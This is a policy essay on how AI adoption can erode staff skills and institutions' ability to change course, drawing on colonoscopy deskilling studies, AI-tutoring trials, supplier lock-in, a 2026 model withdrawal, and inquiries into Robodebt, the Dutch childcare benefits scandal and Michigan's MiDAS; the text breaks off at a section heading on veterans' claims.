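The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Doctors then used AI on some days and not on others, and the researchers compared only examinations done without it. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, the figure was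 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on AI, according to Rogelberg (2025) in *Fortune*.

Other changes at the time could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list, and the centres did nearly twice as many examinations as before. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not adjust for workload and could not adjust for differences missing from the records. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest,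 as would be expected if those earlier rates had been high by chance. The study had no similar centres without AI for comparison.

In the later examinations that did use AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without AI a few months earlier, although this difference could be due to chance. In an earlier trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to 34%. Perhaps the doctors had become less careful even with AI's help, or the device did little to improve detection at these centres. But if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, that would help explain why detection was low both with and without AI.

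A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across. The rate hardly changed for the six experienced doctors, going from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but adjusting for differences between patients left almost no lasting change. The doctors may have lost a little skill, but these results make a loss as large as the Polish figures suggest unlikely. This trial had no comparison group either, and two years of ordinary learning could have hidden some loss among the less experienced doctors.

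Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss might be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work. But doctors at a Japanese hospital also alternated between working with and without AI, for three years, in a department where half the rooms had it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 patients and found no fall in detection when doctors worked without AI. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas at the start got better. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, points out that the research team included developers of the system and that the study left out beginners. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) concedes that the studies differ too much for a definitive conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence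 of deskilling among clinicians and found only the Polish study. The worry that experts will lose their skills is reasonable, but it rests on one uncertain result, and two other studies found no decline.

### Beginners who never learn

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term "never-skilling" for what happens when AI does the work a beginner would have learned from. The evidence for this is stronger because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI.

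In a 2026 trial, Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Anthropic, where they did the research, reports that the developers with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and that AI saved no significant time. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill someone supervising an AI most needs. Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, cautions against reading too much into the result. The trial was small, and a quiz on one task can't show what the developers would know after a year of such work.

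How the AI helps seems to matter a great deal. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but then 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. Students with a version that had guardrails and gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice, and the researchers detected no harm to their exam results.

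Later trials have had mixed results. Fan describes work by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved performance while people had it but lowered their performance afterwards by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. But when Contractor and Reyes gave 211 people a supervised test, those who had studied with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain ideas gained most, while those who had used it to write text lost their advantage when they no longer had it. In both cases, people chose how to use the AI, so keener learners may have asked for more explanations. Bastani and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because they assigned the two versions at random.

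Learning with AI may even produce better experts. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI, those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also appeared to spend about a minute longer looking, perhaps because the AI's frequent alerts had made this a habit. The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so one gifted trainee could account for much of the difference.

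Beginners can also learn the wrong thing from AI, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "mis-skilling". If the benefits office's software adds up the pay from both paydays in a month, a new clerk who learns by reading its decisions will think this is the law. She may then wrongly correct an older colleague who averages the pay.

An office that judged trainees by their output would miss a loss of skill. Fan cites data from 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones.

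Beginners also can't learn the work unless someone hires them, and Fan cites two studies that found falls in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI. Such falls can have other causes, and they don't show that the juniors who still get jobs learn less. But an institution that stops training people can run out of experts quickly. Suppose the benefits office needed 47 clerks to decide claims from scratch before it had software. It now keeps 15 of them, and anyone it hires learns only to review the software's decisions. If a fifth of the remaining original clerks leave each year, only about five people who can decide a claim from scratch will be left after five years, and the monthly figures might not change at all in that time.

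### Forgetting the reasons

An institution can lose knowledge even if everyone in it is competent. Suppose the head of claims adds a box for pay dates to the claim form so that clerks can spot double paydays. Ten years later, her successor wants a shorter form and deletes the box, because everyone who knew what it was for has left. Clerks can then no longer spot double paydays from the form.

In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) calls this kind of knowledge institutional memory, meaning what people know about how a system developed and why it works as it does. Rohde describes how managers can destroy it unintentionally. AI's work looks finished, so they conclude that AI has replaced the ability behind the work. They then hire fewer people and rely more on outside platforms. The people who remember past failures leave, newcomers no longer hear about those failures in conversation,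 and managers discover the loss only when something unusual breaks.

Rohde's paper is a conceptual argument with no new data, so it can't show how often this happens. Institutions also lost knowledge long before AI, whenever experienced people retired. AI may help them keep it, if staff record their reasons and a language model makes old records easy to search. But a model can't find a reason that nobody wrote down, and people seldom write down what all their colleagues know.

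### Skills that can lapse

Some skills aren't worth saving. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) points out that hardly anyone now calculates with logarithm tables. A doctor doesn't need to work out every risk score by hand either, though she should still notice when a score is clinically implausible. Yao separates a task that people no longer need to do from the practice through which they learned to judge its results. Schools and employers that drop the task may accidentally lose that practice too.

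Patients might also reply that they care how many adenomas a doctor finds with AI, not how many she would find without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, in which AI increased detection whatever the doctor's skill. If AI is nearly always available, a gain like this could outweigh some loss of unaided skill.

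The benefits office can do the same sum. Its clerks used to refuse 300 people wrongly each month, and the software wrongly refuses 200. Suppose clerks who never practised would wrongly refuse 450 if they had to take over. If the software is out of action for one month in 50, the office will average 205 wrong refusals a month, still far fewer than 300. Rare breakdowns are therefore a weak reason to keep everybody in practice, much weaker than undetected faults. If an update raised the software's wrong refusals from 200 to 600 a month, and nobody recognised them as wrong for a year, 4,800 more people would go without their money.

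An institution should keep a skill if it would need that skill to do any of the following.

1. Notice that the system is failing. Someone at the benefits office must be able to open a file, work out the claimant's income without help and see that the software has it wrong. This includes the auditors, whose checks are worthless if they learned the rules from the software.
2. Run the fallback, which is a tested way of carrying on the service without the AI system. Fifteen clerks could decide only about 3,200 of the 10,000 claims in a month, so they would also need to judge which people can't wait.
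3. Specify a replacement. Someone has to tell a new supplier what the system must do, including in unusual cases, and recognise when it does something else. Otherwise the office can only ask for a copy of the old software, with its faults.

By this test, clerks can forget how to lay out a refusal letter and stop memorising benefit rates, which they can look up, but they still need to know how to turn payslips into average earnings. Not every clerk needs every skill, but relying on one expert is risky because she may fall ill or leave. Yao adds that even if an AI carried out every task perfectly, people would still have to decide what its goals should be and whether to keep using it. The office would still need people who understood hardship well enough to argue about what a hardship payment is for.

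### Practising without AI

An office can switch off its software in an afternoon, but Heydari notes that giving a task back to people doesn't immediately restore their skill. They have to practise while the software is still working. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. A crude simulator can teach a plant's basic behaviour, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general problem-solving instead of set responses.

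In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. A year later, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still handle the controls and read the instruments, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. US rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, but that doesn't establish how much practice pilots need to stay good at these mental tasks. If clerks are like pilots, they will still know how to average two figures but will get worse at judging whether averaging is appropriate.

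After the Polish study, experts called for regular practice without AI, The Decoder reported, but nobody has established how much is enough, and the colonoscopy studies give conflicting hints. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, so if they did lose skill, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors worked in a department with a similar mix of examinations with and without AI, and showed no decline.

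If the benefits office keeps a holdout, the random set of 500 claims a month that clerks decide without the software, those claims can also keep the clerks in practice. Shared among 15 clerks, they come to about 33 claims each, or 25 hours a month. The whole holdout takes 375 hours, the time of about 2.3 full-time staff. It gives every clerk practice without extra staff time, provided the office rotates the work among all 15 instead of giving it to the two or three who are best at it.

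This would keep clerks familiar with ordinary claims but not with rare ones. About 60 of the 10,000 claims each month involve a double payday. When 47 clerks decided every claim, each met one or two of these a month. A clerk who decides 33 randomly chosen claims a month would meet one about every five months. The office could therefore give each clerk ten unusual old files a month and, straight after each decision, explain the right answer and the reason for it. Clerks could then practise on rare cases without risk to claimants. The ten files would take each clerk 7.5 hours, or about 113 hours for all the clerks together.

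Trainees need more than this, and they need it before they come to depend on the software. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian doctors about AI in colonoscopy. Early-career doctors relied on it most and often responded to every alert, while most late-career doctors had stopped using it. Thirteen interviews can't establish a general pattern, but Barkun and colleagues sensibly propose that younger doctors practise both with and without AI. The office could set aside some real claims for trainees to decide before seeing the software's answer. If two trainees each decided 80 claims a month, and each claim took ninety minutes of a trainee's time and fifteen of an experienced clerk's, they and their supervisors would need 280 hours a month.

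Bainbridge argued that the most successful systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators seldom need to step in and so miss the practice that operators of an unreliable plant get in the course of their work. Managers will still be tempted to cut training hours whenever the software is doing well.

To find out whether the practice is working, the office could give all 15 clerks the same 20 difficult old files twice a year, without AI. That makes 300 decisions, usually enough to reveal a fall from 80% correct to 70%. The office would need to run the first test before it installs the software, to have a baseline for later results. Even then, a steady score wouldn't prove that clerks had lost nothing, since they might have kept improving without the software. The office could check this by keeping a few clerks on manual work for longer and comparing their scores with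 the others'.

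## Whether an institution can change course after committing to AI

Suppose the head of claims at the benefits office learns from an audit that the software refuses everyone with two paydays in a month. She still has 15 clerks who can decide such claims by hand, but she may be unable to fix or replace the software if only the supplier can change the calculation, the contract has three years to run, and other departments use the software's figures.

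### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge explained why institutions often struggle to change course after committing to a technology. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows which of its effects will be harmful. The effects become clear only once many people use it, and by then other things depend on it and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". One of his examples is lead in petrol. Oil companies began adding it in the 1920s to stop engines knocking, and carmakers and refineries then designed engines and fuel around it. When people later wanted to remove the lead to protect health, they had to change the engines and refineries too.

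Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's social effects well enough to rely on the forecasts. He recommended choosing technologies whose faults people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, even if those technologies perform a little worse.

Suppose the benefits office can choose between two programs. Program A wrongly refuses 180 people a month, and its supplier takes a year to make any change. Program B wrongly refuses 200, but the office can change it within a month. Without any new faults, A wrongly refuses 240 fewer people a year. Suppose a change in the law then creates a fault in whichever program the office has, and another 60 people a month are wrongly refused until somebody corrects it. Over a year, that adds 720 wrong refusals with A and 60 with B, a difference of 660. B is therefore the better choice if the chance of such a fault in any year is above about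 36% (240 ÷ 660).

Keeping the ability to change course can also mean giving up some of the benefit of AI. The factories that Narayanan and Kapoor describe gained little from electricity until their owners rebuilt them around it, and the rebuilding was hard to undo. An office that keeps all its old forms and procedures in case it needs them again may never gain much from its software. The dilemma is milder where an institution can test for effects in advance. Testing before launch could have found the double-payday fault, but it could not have shown how carefully clerks would check the software after three years of good results.

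### Authority and alternatives

An institution gains little from having a correctable AI system if it never decides to correct it. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviews research on how much control countries and institutions have over their AI, and proposes two conditions for changing course.

"Authoritative corrigibility" is an institution's ability to bring a well-founded challenge to a decision that can change practice. It requires a way to record the evidence, access to somebody responsible, a reasoned answer that others can review, and the power to act on that answer. "Retained option value" is how far the institution can, in practice, still do something else after committing resources. It might modify the system, switch suppliers, return to a simpler process, or drop the system and keep the service going without it.

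Tran imagines two hospitals that each meet only one condition. At the first, an oversight committee can order staff to stop using a system, but the hospital has no safe way to carry on without it. The second could easily switch systems, but nobody there has to consider complaints. Buying a backup would help the first hospital but not the second.

An institution can keep a system after a complaint and still meet Tran's standard if it documents its reasons and safeguards and remains able to revise the decision. Cancelling a contract is weak evidence that an institution can correct its mistakes, because it may only have run short of money. To find out whether an institution can correct itself, somebody would have to trace a particular complaint to the person who answered it and see what changed. Tran points out that published national indicators mostly don't measure this.

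### How a commitment hardens

Institutions usually lose their alternatives gradually, through decisions that seem sensible at the time. To save storage, the benefits office might delete the payslips and keep only the monthly income that the software calculated. A new supplier couldn't work out anybody's average earnings from the old records. The contract might protect the calculation as a trade secret, so the office couldn't tell a new supplier exactly what to replace. The office might also have dismissed 32 of its 47 clerks, whose skills it can't quickly replace.

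Other procedures come to depend on the software. The housing department stops rent payments when it receives a particular code, and the appeals form has a field for the software's reference number. Before an essential service can leave a cloud provider, Tran writes, it may have to rewrite its applications for a different interface, transfer large datasets, replace the services that check identities and monitor performance, rebuild models it had adapted to its own work, and retrain staff. Much of this was true of payroll and tax software long before AI.

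Early results also set expectations. If the software refuses 3,000 claims a month for two years, managers will see that number as normal. A replacement that pays the 60 workers with two paydays will look too generous, especially if the office tests it by how often it agrees with past decisions. The finance department will have planned its budget without those 60 payments, so correcting the mistake will look like new spending.

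Schweitzer argues that even a good switch is hard to complete because moving from a fairly good arrangement to a better one often means passing through a worse one. In the first months with a new system, clerks are slow and records go missing, so managers who judge it then may go back to the old one. But anybody selling a bad system can also claim that poor early results are temporary. The office should therefore decide before it switches how poor the results it will accept can be, and for how long.

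### When everyone else has adopted it too

An office may also find it hard to leave a system because other offices have stayed. In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur showed that a technology can win a market through early luck and then keep it against a better rival, because each new user makes it more valuable to the others. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model to people who hand work to AI with little checking. The payoff to each adopter is

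*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *r* × *n*.

Here *n* is the number of adopters, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort needed to get them, and *r* is what each adopter adds to everyone's payoff. For benefits offices, *r* might come from sharing forms and recruiting clerks who already know the software. Quality may rise at first, but beyond some number of adopters it falls, because errors spread and people lose the ability to evaluate results. After that, the payoff rises only if *r* is larger than the quality lost with each new adopter, divided by *C*.

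Suppose 100 offices could adopt the same software, and *C* is 1. Quality is 90 until 20 offices have adopted it, then falls by half a point with each further office. If *r* is 0.8, the payoff to each office rises from 90 + 16 = 106 with 20 adopters to 50 + 80 = 130 with 100, even though quality falls from 90 to 50. An office that went back to checking everything by itself might achieve a quality of 95 for twice the effort, a payoff of 47.5. If *r* were 0.3, the payoff from the software would fall from 96 to 80 as adoption grew from 20 offices to 100, but no office would want to leave because 80 is still more than 47.5.

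Hila calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which each adopter does better by delegating, no matter what the others do, though all would do better if they all checked. A prisoner's dilemma doesn't necessarily follow from the equation. In the example with *r* at 0.8, every office does better by its own measure, while the claimants lose.

Hila assumes that all adopters gain equally from one another, that the effort stays the same however many adopt, and that quality depends only on the number of adopters. The conclusion rests mainly on the assumption that quality eventually falls, for which Hila offers no data. If more offices meant more people reporting faults, and the supplier fixed those faults, quality might keep rising. Hila also describes outcomes other than lock-in. A minority of users may keep checking, or institutions may change the payoffs with audits, penalties and rules about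 disclosing AI use.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026, organisations in many countries lost access to two AI models with almost no warning. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control order, issued on national security grounds, that the company received at 5:21pm on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models, for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone, including American customers.

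Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reported the first relaxation of the government's controls on 27 June. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July, when the government lifted the controls.

Many customers still had another model to use. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, had added Fable 5 to its Copilot assistant only three days before the order. It suspended the model on 12 June, but Copilot customers could still use Anthropic's other models, which the order didn't cover (GitHub, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had limited to about 200 organisations.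 The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to use Mythos but did not get access, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*.

For *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, Marchandon interviewed executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision, who said their companies already used models from several suppliers. Some of these were open-weight models, which a company can run on its own servers, where the developer can't switch them off. But a company with several suppliers doesn't necessarily have a fallback. If it uses one model to write code and another to answer customers, losing either will still stop some of its work. The executives didn't say whether they had tried replacing one model with another.

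The withdrawal seems to have done customers little harm. The consultancy Forrester's *Total Recall* describes substantial harm as unlikely because the models were so new that most businesses had not yet built anything important on them. *Cyfrowa pętla na szyi Niemiec. USA mogą sparaliżować ich gospodarkę jednym kliknięciem* (2026), an article in the Polish business newspaper Puls Biznesu, reports no losses, though it treats the episode as a warning about German companies' dependence on the United States. A British MP quoted in the trade publication CXM (2026) said that British hospitals had been piloting the model, but hospitals usually still have their old way of working during a pilot.

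Security teams had more reason to complain. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes an adviser who said the order cut short companies' early experiments in using Mythos to find software weaknesses. More than a hundred executives asked the government to lift the ban.

This was a mild test, because few customers had depended on the models for long. The benefits office would fare worse if it lost software it had used for three years. In 19 days it would receive about 6,300 claims, and its 15 clerks could decide about 2,000, leaving 4,300 people waiting. A fallback can be useful even if it is clearly worse than the system it replaces. Suppose the office could switch the same evening to an older model that wrongly refuses 260 people a month instead of 200. Over 19 days, that would mean about 38 more wrong refusals, which is bad but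 much better than 4,300 undecided claims.

A similar order could come again. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists government action among its business risks.

### Companies that reversed staff cuts

Some companies have changed course by choice. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime to cope, and it took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted it still needed the roles, and let the staff stay. In Tran's terms, the union provided a route to authority, and the bank still had an alternative because it could still reach most of the people who knew the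 work.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took longer. In 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The following year its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again while keeping the assistant. Both cases show that a company can reverse such a decision. They don't show how often companies manage it, and those that regret a cut but can't undo it have little reason to say so publicly.

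### Updates that the customer did not choose

Altering a calculation is much quicker than retraining clerks, so defenders of AI can argue that institutions without software are the ones that can't change course. This advantage depends on the institution controlling the software, but often the supplier decides what to change and when.

On 31 July 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot would drop several models on 1 September, and suggested that people using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro switch to Gemini 3.6 Flash. On 3 September GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot would drop Gemini 3.6 Flash on 2 October. A customer who followed the advice and switched at the deadline would have had the new model for a month. Even if each replacement was an improvement, the benefits office would need about four months of seeded errors to reasonably estimate how many of a model's mistakes its clerks catch. At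 that pace, it would never finish measuring one model before the next arrived.

An update can also introduce errors in cases the software used to get right. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that when developers train a model further on new data, nobody can guarantee that it will still make the same predictions for old data. An update that taught the software to average four-weekly pay might change how it treated self-employed people, so the office would have to rerun all its old test cases, not just those with two paydays.

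The model that answers can change from one request to the next. According to Anthropic, when its safeguards block a request to Fable 5, a less capable model may answer instead. The safeguards cover a few sensitive areas and are unlikely to affect a benefits claim, but the office should still log which model decided each case.

Even customers who try to control updates may not succeed. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but customers had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled thousands of flights over several days. Some customers had set their software to stay a version behind, but that setting didn't apply to this kind of update.

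Changing the software also does not undo its past decisions. If the double-payday fault had run for six months, a developer might correct it in an afternoon, but the office would still have to find and pay 360 people, which it could do only if it had kept their payslips.

### Designing a way out

A staged rollout lets an institution learn more about a system while it is still easy to change course. The benefits office could give the software 500 randomly chosen claims in the first month and audit all of the roughly 150 refusals. If the software wrongly refused 3% of claimants, as the clerks did, the auditors would find about 15 mistakes. If it wrongly refused 6%, they would find about 30. The office would then have wrongly refused 15 more people than the clerks would have, compared with 300 more if it had handed over all 10,000 claims. About three of the 500 claims would involve two paydays,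 so the auditors might spot that fault too. A few months of this would still not reveal slow effects, such as clerks coming to trust the software too much.

A rollback trigger is a result, chosen in advance, that makes the institution return to its previous system. Public bodies have kept automated systems running for years despite warnings, and agreeing on a number before launch leaves less room to argue about whether to switch back. Suppose an office audits 200 refusals a month and returns to its previous system if 25 or more are wrong. If the software wrongly refuses 200 people a month, the auditors will find an average of about 13 mistakes, and chance alone will set off the trigger about once in 500 months. If wrong refusals double to 400, the trigger will go off in about two months out of three, and at 600 it will go off almost every month. Somebody needs the authority to switch back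 at once, and the previous system must still be available, which it won't be if the supplier has withdrawn it.

An expiry date means the system stops unless somebody decides to keep it. For example, the office's permission to use the software might end after two years unless the head of claims published audit results that justified renewing it. If a replacement would take nine months to install, she would have to review the software at least nine months before the contract ended, or she would have little choice but to renew.

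A second supplier is most useful if it already handles some of the work, perhaps a tenth of the claims, because the office then knows that it can do the job. The two suppliers should not share a weak point. For example, the US government could issue the same order to two American companies, or two products may run on the same underlying model. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so a second supplier protects the office better against losing the service than against bad decisions.

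An institution learns most about its alternatives by trying them. Tran considers a tested migration, a funded plan for continuing the service and staff with the right expertise better evidence than a list of suppliers or a contractual right to leave. Once a year, the office could export 500 old claims, load them into the other supplier's system and compare its decisions with the auditors' answers. If the exported files lacked pay dates, the office would find out while it could still change what it stored. Clerks could also run the service by hand for two days to see how quickly a backlog built up. Tran adds that an alternative is feasible only for a given standard of service and period. For example, a migration that takes a year would not help with an order that takes effect in an evening.

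The office also needs a way to accept good corrections quickly without accepting every update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer applying to sell a device can include a plan that lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes need a new application.

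The benefits office could put a similar plan in its contract. The supplier could update benefit rates, or improve how the software reads smudged dates, as soon as the new version passed the office's own test claims. It would need the office's consent to use new kinds of data or change how the software calculates income. Such a plan covers only foreseen changes, so the contract should also let the office keep the old version running while it decides about any others.

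## What inquiries found when automated public decisions went wrong

Governments have been automating benefit decisions for more than a decade, and official inquiries have examined some of the worst results. The best-known cases come from Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan. All three systems used simple rules or older statistical models, so they provide little evidence about how often today's language models make mistakes. They are better evidence about how institutions react when someone points out a mistake, and about whether software caused the harm or only increased the harm done by an institution that ignored complaints.

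### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. The scheme, known as Robodebt, aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the income people reported while on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and nobody explained the difference, the department divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that much every fortnight.

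Australian law, however, based the benefit on what someone actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then earns nothing and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $100 that she earns in the same fortnight. She earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to the full $500. But her yearly income of 13 × $2,000 = $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. The department would calculate that it had overpaid her by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and demand $5,850 that she didn't owe. An expert witness to the later inquiry, writing for Austaxpolicy, noted that averaging was especially unreliable for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

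Averaging would have been right for the cleaner in the imaginary benefits office, because the law there uses average earnings. The Australian software's arithmetic was correct, so testing it would not have revealed the error; someone had to compare the calculation with the law.

People did this early on. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that this averaging would be unlawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard first appeals, ruled against debts based on it. The mistake had left little evidence, because the department held yearly totals and the payslips that could disprove a debt were often years old. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the scheme in effect made people prove that they owed nothing. But enough of them appealed for the tribunal to recognise the fault.

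The tribunal's decisions then failed to get the rule corrected. First-tier rulings were not public. An appeal would have made the cases public, but the department never filed one. The inquiry, quoted in The Canberra Times, said the department "felt free to reject the reasoning". The department adjusted individual debts and went on averaging. In 2019, when a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the department reduced it to zero before the court could rule. Argyris called this kind of correction single-loop, and here it kept a judge from reviewing the faulty rule.

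An outside check was also inadequate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2017) found problems with the system's usability, transparency and communication that better planning and testing could have reduced. It noted that the department had already made improvements, but these left averaging in place. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. The government did not stop raising debts from averaging alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose another court case.

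Automation explains Robodebt's scale better than its original mistake. Services Australia lists the first version as a "Manual Intervention Process", so the scheme began with staff doing much of the work. The department had been investigating about 20,000 mismatches a year, and under the automated version it was soon sending about that many letters a week. Staff who had to contact an employer about each case could not have raised so many false debts. But the fixed rule also made the damage easier to trace. Once the government accepted that averaging income was unlawful, it could identify most of the people affected from its own records and refund them.

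### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks their claims later. For years it applied the law so harshly that a family unable to prove it had paid its full share of the costs could lose the benefit for the whole year. A family that had received €9,000 and couldn't account for €200 could owe all €9,000. The authority also labelled many parents fraudsters, which stopped them from repaying in affordable instalments. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents.

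From 2013 the authority used a risk model that learned from past checks and picked out applications for staff to examine. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff weren't told why the model had picked an application, so they had little basis for disagreeing with its choice.

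But much of the harm came from people working without the model. In one case, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of its customers as a group. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families and told the authority in August 2017 to apologise and compensate them. Five months earlier Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, had written a memo that also recommended compensation. Managers set it aside, and parliament didn't learn of it until 2020. As in Australia, the institution carried on after people had told it about the mistake.

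The model made the selection of families unfair, but people chose the all-or-nothing reading of the law that ruined them. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. A random audit would also have missed many of the worst demands, because auditors who compared them with the accepted reading of the law would have marked them as correct. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. The government resigned the next month.

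### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 and for almost two years used it to accuse people of fraud without human review. MiDAS looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records, then sent the claimants a questionnaire. The questionnaire often went to online accounts they had stopped using when their benefits ended, and the system treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, which also had to be repaid, so someone accused of wrongly claiming $1,000 owed $5,000 before interest. According to claimants who sued, MiDAS also spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, so someone who lost her job halfway through the quarter would seem to have kept earning. This would be the same error that Robodebt made.

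The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period. The software had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. (The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases.) Staff had some involvement in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. Altogether, the agency had falsely accused people about 44,000 times, or in 70% of cases.

These figures are the closest the three cases come to comparing software with people. They suggest that human involvement helped, but the agency didn't assign cases at random, so staff may have handled different kinds of case. A 44% error rate is still terrible. Staff were working with the same mismatches and unanswered questionnaires as the software, so they had little independent information.

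Correction failed at an earlier stage in Michigan than in the other two cases. Many people first learned they had been accused when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline to appeal had passed, so appeals would have revealed few of the agency's mistakes. Lawsuits, auditors and journalists eventually forced a change. The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, but a class action over the harm did not reach a settlement, of $20 million, until 2022.

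### Veterans' claims in the United States

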